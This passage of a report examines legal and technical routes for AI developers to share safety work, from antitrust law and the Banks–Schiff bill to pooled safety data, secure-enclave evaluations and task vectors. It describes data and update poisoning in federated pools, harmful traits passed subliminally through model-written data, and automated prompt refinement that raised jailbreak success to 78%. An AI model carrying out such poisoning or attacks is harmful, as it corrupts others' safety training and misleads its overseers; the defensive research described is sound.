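AI developers could misuse a pool in this way. Suppose three of them study an expensive method for monitoring their models, find that it works, and jointly tell the government that it is years away from being practical. Officials who get all their technical information from those companies would struggle to prove otherwise. The California episode suggests two precautions. Members could share findings but decide separately when to adopt a method and what to tell regulators, and outside researchers could have enough access to test the same methods themselves.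 However, requiring members to decide separately would rule out the joint commitments that some advocates of cooperation want most.

### Protections that already exist

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason. It can also limit damages to the plaintiff's actual losses, rather than triple that amount, and lets the winning side recover its lawyers' fees in some cases. Felstead thinks carefully drafted safety projects could qualify, because the act covers theoretical analysis, experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information. However, the act expressly excludes agreements that restrict output, so it could protect a joint testing programme but not a joint pause.

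Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states how the department views a specific plan. Felstead describes this as more onerous, since the companies have to set out their plan and wait for an answer. Even a favourable letter wouldn't stop a customer or a state from suing.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange signs of a cyber threat, or defences against one, for cybersecurity purposes without violating antitrust law. A warning that someone is trying to steal model parameters would fit this description well, but a discovery that a training method teaches models to hide their reasoning would fit it poorly because no attacker is involved. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the act already covers certain research shared between AI developers, but would prefer Congress to say so explicitly. The act is also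 a poor basis for a long project because it has depended on repeated extensions. In February 2026, Congress renewed it only until the end of September, as Cybersecurity Dive reported.

For more general advice, companies used to rely on guidelines for collaboration between competitors that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in 2000. These described "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to harm competition. The agencies withdrew them in December 2024, saying the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and hadn't kept up with the law. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, voted against the withdrawal.

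The two agencies have since opened a joint public inquiry into new guidelines, and several commenters asked them to protect safety work between AI developers. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Officials have given companies little indication of what to expect. In April the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, Omeed Assefi, told a conference that he wanted America to be an AI "giant" without companies breaking the rules on sharing information, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). In September a senior American official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

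European Union law has a standing exemption from its competition rules for some joint research. The regulation, which the Commission renewed in 2023, assumes that research partnerships do most good when partners contribute complementary skills or assets, as Felstead notes. Two developers with the same skills and data would have a weaker case than a developer and a specialist in testing. Competitors must also have a combined market share of no more than 25%, which the largest AI developers together might well exceed. They could still cooperate above that limit, but they would have to justify the arrangement themselves.

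### The September 2026 essay and the lawsuit

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together so that safety work could catch up. He acknowledged that antitrust law might be an obstacle and wanted the US government to mediate between the companies, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

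Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed the same day that developers needed to pace their progress, and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. But he wrote that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or a new law. Three days later Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global policy work, said that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and didn't need a waiver to do so. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), he compared this to the way airlines have long helped each other on safety.

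The two companies may disagree less than it seems, because OpenAI can invite in evaluators or discuss test results with rivals without agreeing to delay any release. However, Altman's reply does not show that OpenAI's lawyers would approve a shared limit on the pace of development. Still, the replies are evidence against the claim that antitrust law prevents all safety discussions, because three of the largest developers were already having them.

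Six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, and that subscribers will get less for their money. Their main evidence is that Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals on 12 September. They also cite a July statement, signed by senior staff at several developers, about the competitive pressure that keeps any company from slowing down alone.

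According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes them calling the joint approach a "shortcut" that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability". Their central claim, that competitors may not decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous, closely follows the Supreme Court's reasoning about the engineers.

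The plaintiffs may find it hardest to prove that there was an agreement. Section 1 requires a commitment of some kind, and four executives who say in public that the industry should slow down have only expressed an opinion. Private messages in which the companies settled what each would delay and for how long would strengthen the case. The plaintiffs would also have to show that subscribers received less than they otherwise would have.

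The companies had not responded to the claims by 19 September, and no ruling has been reported since, so the case is not yet evidence that joint safety work is illegal. But it shows how quickly private plaintiffs can sue over a public discussion of cooperation, whatever federal officials think of it. Companies' lawyers may now advise executives to say less about their rivals' proposals, which would make it harder for developers to learn whether others are willing to cooperate.

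### The Banks–Schiff bill

A proposal was already before Congress when Amodei wrote his essay. In July 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Representative Bob Latta had offered similar wording in the House a month earlier, as an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*.

The sponsors present the bill largely as a defence against foreign rivals, above all Chinese companies that copy American models by training their own on the answers, a practice called distillation. Senator Schiff's office, in its *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), argues that developers are the first to notice such attacks but hesitate to coordinate a response with competitors. The bill itself covers much more. It applies to AI that could:

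- fall into the hands of certain foreign states or companies they control, in a way that seriously threatens national security;
- substantially help someone develop or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons;
- disrupt critical infrastructure;
- reduce people's ability to monitor, control or shut it down;
- improve itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these;
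- give intruders access that creates such a risk or benefits those foreign states.

The bill would let companies exchange information or assistance about these risks without violating antitrust law. "Assistance" includes software, hardware, data and staff, so the bill would cover nearly everything that developers might pool. The receiving company would have to use what it got for security purposes and have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses.

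A second provision covers agreements to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing beforehand, describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction, but they wouldn't have to wait for approval. This provision would change the law on joint slowdowns, although press accounts usually describe the bill as a measure for sharing information.

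The protection has practical limits. It is an affirmative defence, so someone can still sue the companies, which must then prove that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk, with at most an insubstantial part of their conduct serving another purpose. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop an arrangement by showing that it would probably increase the overall security risk. That power could matter in a case like that of the car makers, who allegedly used joint work on a danger to delay dealing with it.

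"Exclusive purpose" may be hard to prove for the research that developers would most like to exchange. If developer A gives developer B a method such as RLHF for a safety project and B's next product improves, a plaintiff could argue that the exchange also had a commercial purpose, or that B's internal controls had failed. Sharing a guard model or a list of dangerous requests would raise fewer such problems.

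The bill's definition also leaves out much everyday safety work. Shared research on biased answers, false statements or chatbots that encourage self-harm would be covered only if it also concerned one of the listed risks. Developers working together on these problems would still have to rely on the rule of reason.

The bill's prohibitions on price-fixing, market division and exchanges of price or cost information refer only to sharing information and assistance, not to agreements to delay AI. The exclusive-purpose requirement should still prevent companies from using a safety delay to keep prices up, though a plaintiff would have to persuade a court of the companies' real motives. A clearer rule would apply the same prohibitions to both provisions.

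By mid-September the bill had been folded into an annual defence bill, according to an unnamed source in the Claims Journal report, which described the chance of Congress passing any AI proposal before the end of the year as slim. Democrats won majorities in both houses in the November elections, but it was still unclear what they would do about AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If the present Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

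### The charge that cooperation protects incumbents

Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said of the calls for an antitrust exemption that "everyone should be deeply suspicious". He was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he was alarmed by the combination of requests for new regulations, which make it harder for newcomers to enter a market, and for an exemption, which would then let the companies already in it coordinate. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that the Trump administration described the companies' request as "moat-digging" in October.

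Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, similarly argued that a small group of companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules for such an important technology "behind an antitrust waiver". Cohere competes with those companies and would suffer from rules that favoured them, so it has an interest in this argument, as Anthropic has in its own. According to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026), critics have raised the same concern about a standards body that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are reportedly planning.

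Companies have used safety standards against competitors. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head*, a 1988 Supreme Court case, a fire-safety association was considering whether to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipes recruited new members to attend the association's meeting and vote against approval. The Court ruled that antitrust law applied to this conduct even though many governments routinely adopted the association's code as law.

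Pooling can help or hurt incumbents, depending on the arrangement. If the large developers publish a good guard model, a start-up can enter the market more cheaply because it doesn't have to build its own. If they agree that every serious developer needs a secure testing facility costing hundreds of millions of dollars, they may be the only ones able to afford one. A pool that admits only current leaders would give its members better safety tools than any newcomer has, and customers might then avoid the newcomer.

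Open membership would answer much of Ferguson's and Gomez's objection, but the pool could no longer choose whom it helps and would lose a safeguard against drawing in careless developers. As a compromise, the pool could admit any developer that meets published safety conditions, with someone other than its members deciding who qualifies. The conditions could still be expensive to meet, so this would only reduce the problem.

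### An exemption or existing law?

Supporters of an exemption mostly argue that a company may avoid lawful cooperation because it can't be sure a court will find it lawful, and years of litigation are expensive even for the winner. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, published an argument that this uncertainty discourages useful joint work, including measures against distillation, and that the Banks–Schiff bill would correct it. Anthropic had already asked the government in 2024 for guidance on what safety coordination the law allows.

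No one knows how much cooperation the law has prevented. The main evidence is what companies say, but a company that wants an exemption has reason to exaggerate its legal concerns, and one already talking to its rivals has reason to understate them to avoid suggesting that the talks might be illegal. A project that developers planned and then dropped on legal advice would be better evidence, but companies seldom publish such advice.

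Those who think existing law is enough point to the rule of reason and the tools already available. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts whether agreements to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One wanted prompt answers to requests for review letters, and another doubted that today's agencies would do the job well. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the panel, so the answers are informed opinions rather than a survey of the profession.

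One panellist raised a more serious problem with relying on existing law. If officials or judges approve a slowdown because it makes people safer, they are weighing a loss of competition against a benefit unrelated to it. The decision about the engineers may forbid this, and the panellist feared that companies would soon offer other social benefits as excuses. The panellist still preferred guidance to an exemption, because agencies can correct a mistake more easily than Congress can.

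Agencies can withdraw guidance, as they did in December 2024, and guidance doesn't bind private plaintiffs. New guidelines could have reassured the four companies about federal enforcement, but couldn't have stopped the companies' subscribers from suing. A statute could give the companies a defence against such suits, though the Banks–Schiff bill would do so only if they had notified the Justice Department before agreeing to slow down.

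Felstead suggests several intermediate measures. Congress could amend the joint research act to permit limits on output that demonstrably reduce a specific risk, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability. The limits would have to be temporary, and the process would have to be transparent and open to review. Congress could also pass an exemption for sharing information on AI risks, modelled on the one for cyber threats. The agencies could state in new guidelines that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

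These measures would suit different kinds of cooperation. Joint tests and reports of flaws already have a good defence, so clear guidelines and review letters might be enough to persuade most companies' lawyers. An agreed slowdown has a much weaker defence, and guidance that declared it acceptable might not survive in court. Felstead thinks a legal duty would be the cleanest solution, though the least likely in the near term. If a statute required developers to stop when a model crossed a defined capability threshold, companies that stopped would be obeying the law and would need no agreement with each other.

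## Experiments on pooling safety data

Even if a change in the law allowed one developer to give its safety data to another, the data might be useless to the receiver. Safety data are the examples developers use to train and test a model's responses to dangerous requests. They include harmful requests paired with good answers, people's judgements about which of two answers is better, records of how customers have misused a model, and test questions. Developers also train guard models on some of this material.

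A small set of safety examples can be enough to change a model. *Safety Tax* (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,000 safety examples, with five passes through the data, then tested it on harmful questions it had not seen and on mathematics and science problems. The safety training reduced the model's reasoning ability, so using safety data can make a model less capable even when the data is free.

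### When one developer's data fit another's model

Suppose developer A sends developer B 10,000 answers, each with a label that marks it as acceptable or unacceptable. The labels help B only if both companies draw the line in the same place. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe an attempt to draw one line for the whole industry. AILuminate is a safety test from MLCommons, a nonprofit association that develops benchmarks for AI. Its working group, which included staff from Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed on 12 categories of harmful answer:

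- Physical hazards: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons such as nerve gas.
- Non-physical hazards: non-violent crimes, hate, defamation, and violations of privacy or intellectual property.
- Hazards that depend on the context: sexual content, and specialised advice on health, law, finance or elections.

The details of each category are harder to agree on than the list of categories. Under AILuminate's rules, medical advice is acceptable if it comes with a disclaimer, even if the advice is wrong. A developer that lets its model give medical advice without a disclaimer would have to relabel those examples. A false and damaging claim is unacceptable if it concerns a living person and acceptable if the person died at least 25 years ago. The rule doesn't cover people who died more recently. Companies can also drop the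 two context-dependent categories, because sexual content is a fault in a children's app but may be the purpose of another product.

Harmful requests are therefore easier to share than labelled answers, because B can collect its own model's answers and judge them by its own policy. Preference judgements are probably the hardest to share, because they reflect a company's taste in length, tone and caution as well as safety, and B may not want its model to sound like A's.

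B also needs permission to use the data, and needs it in a form its software can read, with details such as each request's language and the kind of user it represents. MLCommons owns all the prompts its suppliers wrote, can release them under a public licence, and forbids the suppliers to sell them to anyone else. Records of misuse are harder to share because they contain real people's conversations. Ghosh and colleagues considered it almost impossible to use real conversations, partly for privacy reasons, so MLCommons paid companies to invent the requests.

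### Why some test questions stay secret

Once a test question is public, it can end up in a model's training data. The model may then handle that question well without being any safer on others. AILuminate therefore has two sets of 12,000 prompts, each with 1,000 per category. MLCommons drew both sets at random from the same pool. Developers can practise on one set, and MLCommons keeps the other confidential and uses it to grade models. It has published a tenth of the practice set and provides the rest on request. Because the sets are alike, a model that does much better on the practice questions has probably learned those particular questions. MLCommons also holds prompts in reserve to replace official ones.

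MLCommons also keeps its marking system secret, in which several language models together judge whether an answer breaks the rules. A developer with a copy could use it to block every answer it would mark as a violation. The developer's product would then get a perfect score but still give harmful answers that the system misses.

The top grade, Excellent, requires violations in no more than 0.1% of answers, or 12 out of 12,000. MLCommons sets the other grades relative to a reference score, which is the worse score of the two safest models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and fairly open weights. If the reference score is 2%, a model with violations in 1% of its answers gets Very Good and one with violations in 6% gets Poor. The standard rises as the open models improve, so developers that share safety data openly could make a good grade harder for everyone to get, including themselves.

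The grades are rough because the marking system tends to flag safe answers as unsafe, and the uncertainty for one model can span several grades. Each test also consists of a single request and a single answer, with no expert attackers. In an exploratory study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval used software to improve harmful prompts step by step, raising their success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Techniques that worked on one system often worked less well on another. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that B may learn less about its own model from A's collection of successful attacks than the size of the collection implies.

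### Sharing fingerprints instead of content

Some material is too harmful to pass around, and in the case of child sexual abuse images it is also illegal to possess. Online platforms share fingerprints of these images, called hashes, which let a company recognise a picture without having a copy of it:

1. A person confirms that the image is illegal. At the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British nonprofit, assessors view and grade every image and a second team checks their work, according to IWF's *All-time hash data*.
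2. Software turns the image into a short string of numbers. PhotoDNA, a tool from Microsoft, removes the colour, divides the picture into a grid and records how the brightness changes in each part.
3. The organisation adds the string to a list that other companies can use.
4. A platform computes the same kind of string for each picture that users upload and measures how far it is from those on the list. A resized or slightly altered copy gives nearly the same numbers, so the software counts anything close enough as a match.
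5. The platform removes the picture, and may report it or close the account.

The IWF added 317,101 images and videos to its hash list in 2025, according to the *Internet Watch Foundation Annual Report 2025*. Google also contributes hashes of newly found images to a database at the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States, according to its *Transparency Report*. However, companies have to use the same hashing tool to share hashes, because other software cannot match a PhotoDNA hash. The Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against child abuse online, found that 37 of its members used PhotoDNA in 2025, 21 used Safer Hash and 13 used PDQ, with many using more than one.

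The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) runs a similar database for terrorist content, which held 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts in 2024 (GIFCT, 2025). Agreeing on what to include is harder than with child abuse images. Tech Against Terrorism, which keeps its own list, points out that context often determines whether such content breaks a law or a platform's rules. The same clip of an attack, with the same hash, might be propaganda in one post and news in another. A GIFCT working group has reviewed the criteria for inclusion, and GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* announced changes for 2025 to make the database more accurate and transparent.

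Anthropic was among seven companies that joined the forum in 2025, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026). An AI developer can use hashes to recognise known images that people upload to its model, and could also use them to check the images its model produces. But hashes are poorly suited to most of what developers would want to share about how models behave. A user can ask for the same dangerous instructions in thousands of ways that share hardly any words, and the model can word its answer differently each time. If a model tends to comply with dangerous requests when they are presented as fiction, developers would want to share that pattern, which a list of known texts would not capture.

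The Tech Coalition's Lantern programme shares information about conduct, which is closer to what AI developers need. When a company finds child exploitation, it acts on its own service and then sends the other members a signal, such as an account name, a web address or a description of suspicious behaviour like repeated attempts to move conversations with children to another platform. According to an assessment by BSR, a consultancy, companies should review each signal by hand and confirm that a user has broken the company's own rules before acting on it. Members can therefore cooperate without having identical policies.

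Lantern had 31 participating companies in 2025, and three of them were financial institutions, which receive signals but don't send any. Tech Coalition's *Lantern 2025 transparency report* counts nearly a million signals that year, out of more than two million since the programme began in 2023. Compared with the figures in Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*, however, companies took much less action in response:

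| Action after a signal from another company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| Pieces of content | 7,048 | 17,778 |
| Web addresses | 135,077 | 27,646 |

The total fell by about two thirds. Signals may have become less useful, receivers may have reviewed fewer of them, or a few large cases may have inflated the 2024 figures. The number of signals is a poor measure of what a pool achieves. AI developers could run a similar exchange about people who misuse their models, alongside the information about flaws that Frontier Model Forum members share. One obvious signal to send would be an account that a company had closed because its user sought help with a weapon.

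### Training together on separate data

Hashes let companies recognise material but don't help a model learn from it. Federated learning does, because several owners train one model while each keeps its data at home:

1. A coordinator sends every participant the same starting model.
2. Each participant trains its copy on its own data for a short time.
3. Each sends back the changes in the parameters and keeps the data.
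4. The coordinator averages the changes, usually giving more weight to participants with more data, and applies the result to the common model.
5. The coordinator sends out the new version, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose A has 3,000 examples and its training raises one parameter by 0.04, while B has 1,000 examples and its training lowers the same parameter by 0.02. The weighted average is 0.75 × 0.04 − 0.25 × 0.02, so the common model's parameter rises by 0.025.

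This method works only if all the developers train the same model. Rival developers are unlikely to train their main products this way, because each would have to give the others a copy of its model. They could more plausibly train a common guard model or a small open model for safety research.

*FIRM* (2025) tested federated training meant to make a model both more helpful and less harmful. In one experiment, two simulated participants trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters. Its harmlessness score rose from 0.08 to 0.11 and its helpfulness score from 0.48 to 0.70. Helpfulness therefore improved much more than harmlessness, although the two scores aren't directly comparable. The paper also reports good results with 16 participants, but the computation required limited the Llama test to two. Two is a realistic number for a first agreement between developers,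 but real developers, unlike simulated participants, may disagree about policy or withhold their best data.

Keeping data on each developer's own servers doesn't fully protect it, because an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training examples from the parameter changes that developers share. *SafeLM* (2026) encrypts these changes so that the coordinator can add them up without reading them. It also compresses them, and reports 96.9% less communication per round and 98.0% accuracy in detecting harmful content. That accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how rare harmful content is, because if only 2% of the examples were harmful, a detector that approved everything would also score 98%. One step in the system, which a developer could use without joining a pool, corrects for the imbalance between common and rare classes. Removing it lowered accuracy by 3.8 percentage points, more than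 removing any other part tested.

### Running secret tests on secret models

A secret test question doesn't stay secret for long if the tester has to send it to a closed model, because the question passes through the developer's computers. MLCommons lists this among the ways a benchmark can become unreliable. Contracts and promises not to keep records offer some protection. Sending the model to the tester instead would expose its parameters.

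A secure enclave can protect both sides. It is a sealed-off part of a computer that encrypts its memory, so that even the machine's owner can't read what is inside. The chip also signs a record of the software in the enclave, which lets each side check that only the agreed program is there before it sends anything. Engineers call this check attestation. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes how a test works with PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined:

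1. The developer prepares its model and the code to run it, and the evaluator prepares its questions and its scoring code.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power.
3. Both upload their material, and may hide parts of their code from each other.
4. Both review the code, and nothing runs until both have approved it.
5. The program runs, and the result goes to one side or both, as they agreed beforehand.

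*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 rehearsal by OpenMined, Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute. It used no secret material. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows from a public biology data set stood in for the institute's questions. Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes with everyone on one call. Transferring files and running the computation took only 71 seconds of this, so most of the time went on reaching agreement. The evaluator could also see the model's architecture, which a company would normally want to hide. When a large model is spread over many chips, the timing of messages between them might leak further secrets.

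Google DeepMind took part in a test with real secrets, announced in August 2026 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that the auditing organisation AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unreleased MLCommons prompts. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it on its own prompts. Neither evaluator could see the model's parameters, and Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses. The enclaves ran on Google's cloud. In the 2024 design, nobody had to trust the cloud provider, but both sides had to trust whoever ran the attestation service. An evaluator that distrusted Google would therefore want someone else to run that service.

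Two developers, A and B, could test each other's unreleased models in the same way, and each would give away far less than in an ordinary exchange. But the secrecy limits what they learn. If B sees only its score, it knows that its model has a weakness but not which requests expose it, so it can't easily fix the problem. B also can't judge whether A's questions are fair, and A needs further proof that the model B put in the enclave is the one B will sell. They could agree to reveal a few of the failed questions afterwards, and A could then replace them. NIST, the American standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations of this kind and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

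### How one contributor can spoil a pool

When a coordinator averages parameter changes, every participant has some control over the result. Suppose nine honest developers each want to raise a parameter by 0.01 and a tenth sends a change of −1. The average is −0.091, so the parameter falls even though nine of the ten developers wanted to raise it. If the coordinator took the median instead, the parameter would rise by 0.01. Many defences similarly ignore changes that are far from the rest.

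*Safe-FedLLM* (2026) tested a defence in a pool where 30% of the participants were malicious. The participants trained Llama 3.1 8B with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The defence checks each participant's added parameters for signs of harmful training and filters out suspicious ones. On one safety measure, the best version scored 52.7% higher than Multi-Krum, an older method that keeps the changes closest to one another. This relative gain is equivalent to a rise from 40 points to 61. The best version doubled the number of trained parameters to 6.82 million, which is still less than 0.1% of the model, and added almost no time. The defence also improved safety on a second model, Qwen2.5-7B. Real attackers might adapt to the defence once they knew how it worked.

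Defences that ignore unusual changes can also exclude an honest developer. If only one developer has seen a certain kind of misuse, its changes may look unusual, even though they are the changes other developers most need.

Ordinary shared collections have the same weakness, because a contributor can label harmful answers as good ones. Spot checks are better at catching careless work than at catching a few deliberate errors. Fifteen volunteers checked AILuminate's prompts for realism, each reviewing 30 to 50, for a total of at most 750. In a pool of 24,000 examples with 24 bad ones, someone who checked 750 at random would miss all 24 about 47% of the time. *FedDetox* (2026) proposes cleaning the data on each participant's own device before training. This would help with careless participants, but a dishonest one could skip it.

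### Hidden traits in data that models write

Developers increasingly use models to write training examples, and training on these can change a model's behaviour even if every example looks harmless. Cloud and colleagues (2025) first reported this effect in *Subliminal Learning*. In a typical experiment, described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then train a student model on those numbers. The student sometimes develops a preference for cats too, although the data never mention them. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in several OpenAI models and in Qwen2.5-7B, and Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found it in a small Google model.

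Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher model could pass on harmful tendencies as well as harmless ones like a love of cats, even after filtering. Developers who pool data can't rely on people or software to read the examples and remove the bad ones, because no example is bad on its own.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models, meaning the models from which their later training started. A simplified calculation shows why the base matters. Suppose both start with the same parameters, and the teacher's special training changes them by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J describes how the output responds to each parameter. Training the student to copy the teacher's output moves the student's parameters in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and Δ is

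Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²,

which is never negative. So the student moves towards the teacher's special training if it moves at all, whether the inputs are about cats or numbers. With a different base model, the student's outputs respond to its parameters in a different way, and nothing guarantees that copying the teacher will move it in the same direction. The calculation covers one small step, whereas real training takes many larger ones.

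*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA. If that is right, developers that train all of a model's parameters may face less risk. But the calculation doesn't depend on LoRA, and Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect in a small image classifier by training all of its parameters. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service for customers adjusts its models, so experiments on those models can't easily settle the question.

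The risk is probably lower between frontier developers that each train their own base model than between companies that build on the same open one. Members of a pool could reduce it further by recording which model wrote each example, so that no member trains on the output of a model closely related to its own. MLCommons already required its suppliers to mark prompts that a language model had written or translated.

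## Experiments on moving safety between models through parameters

A developer that receives safety data still has to train its own model on that data. Receiving the parameters changed by another developer's training would save work. Researchers can transfer safety this way between models that started as the same model, but between models with different origins they have mostly transferred only part of the effect.

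### Why parameters don't fit another model

Most of a model's parameters are in large tables of numbers, called matrices, arranged in layers. If developer A's matrices have 4,000 rows and developer B's have 5,000, a change to A's numbers has no obvious place in B's. The models may also have different numbers of layers. Each model handles text using a vocabulary of numbered pieces called tokens, and these vocabularies usually differ. Token 500 might be "cat" in A's model and "ing" in B's, so the parameters for token 500 have unrelated functions in the two models.

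Copying A's safety changes into B's model can fail even if both models have the same design and training data. Training starts from random numbers, so the same subject can end up at different positions in a layer in the two models. Suppose position 1 in A's model responds to questions about medicine and position 2 to questions about explosives, while B's model has them the other way round. If A's safety training makes its model refuse when position 2 is active, the same change would make B's model refuse medical questions and still answer questions about explosives. This example is simplified, since real models usually spread a subject over many positions.

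Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026) included a test of crudely copying parameter changes between models in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*. They trained an image-recognition model on eight tasks, such as reading traffic signs, then padded the parameter changes to fit a wider model and added them to it. The wider model's average accuracy was 58.5% with these changes, 58.8% without them, and 59.0% with random numbers added instead.

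### Task vectors

Copying works much better if A and B start from the same model. A's safety training changes each parameter by some amount, and the list of these changes is called a task vector, or a safety vector when it concerns safety. B can add it to its own model:

τ = θ_after − θ_before

θ_new = θ + λτ.

Here θ_before and θ_after are the parameters before and after A's safety training, θ is B's parameters, and λ sets how strongly B applies the change.

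Suppose the common model has three parameters: 0.50, −0.20 and 0.80. After A's safety training they are 0.45, 0.10 and 0.80, so τ = (−0.05, 0.30, 0). B has trained the same starting model on medical questions, and its parameters are 0.60, −0.25 and 1.10. With λ = 1, B's new parameters are 0.55, 0.05 and 1.10. B keeps most of its medical training, which mainly changed the third parameter, and gains most of A's safety training, which mainly changed the second.

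Moving safety from A to B through parameters can work because each parameter still has roughly the same function in both models. If the same parameters had changed in opposite directions in A and B, B would have lost some medical skill in becoming safer. Subliminal learning also depends largely on a common base model.

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced the method in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) and showed that subtracting a task vector can remove a behaviour. They trained GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, on toxic comments, which raised the toxic share of its output from 4.8% to 57%. They then subtracted the resulting change in parameters from the original model, and the toxic share fell to 0.8%. Training the original model on polite comments reduced the share only to 1.8%. The edited model was slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

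In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) used a safety vector to repair models damaged by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on examples of a particular task, which can weaken its safety training even if the examples are harmless. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has seven billion parameters, separately on Chinese, Hindi, English, computer code and mathematics.

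To get the safety vector, the researchers trained a copy of the safe model to comply with 100 harmful questions, then subtracted the copy's parameters from the safe model's. The difference should mostly reflect safety. Comparing the model before and after its original safety training would have captured more than safety, because methods such as RLHF also make a model more helpful.

The original model gave harmful answers to about 2% of the test questions. When fine-tuning changed all of its parameters, the average rose to 22%, and adding half of the safety vector brought it down to 5%. Performance on the fine-tuned tasks fell by about 0.5% on average. The researchers took their 100 harmful questions from the same test, but the vector also worked on a separate set of questions, where the harmful share fell from 11% to 2%. It was less effective in Vietnamese, where the share fell from 45% to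 24%, while the original model's was 10%.

Bhardwaj and colleagues left transfer to other language models for future work. *EnchTable* (2025) gets its safety vector from a stand-in model. The stand-in must have the same architecture as the model that will receive the vector, but the method needs no other information about that model.

### Small sets of added parameters

A full task vector is as large as the model, but a LoRA adapter is much smaller. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in one layer has about 16.8 million parameters. LoRA leaves these unchanged and trains two narrow matrices, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096, which together have 65,536 parameters, about 0.4% as many. Their product has the same shape as the original matrix, so it can be added to the original. An adapter is the set of these pairs for the layers a developer wants to change.

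Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGene*, made safety adapters that a company can reuse after each new round of fine-tuning:

1. They took a safe model and slightly damaged the safety of a copy.
2. They attached an adapter to the copy and trained it to answer harmful requests as the safe model would, without spoiling its ordinary answers.
3. They kept the adapter only in layers that responded more strongly to harmful requests than to harmless ones.
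4. They attached what was left to a fine-tuned model and used a few examples to adjust a single number per layer, which sets the adapter's strength there.

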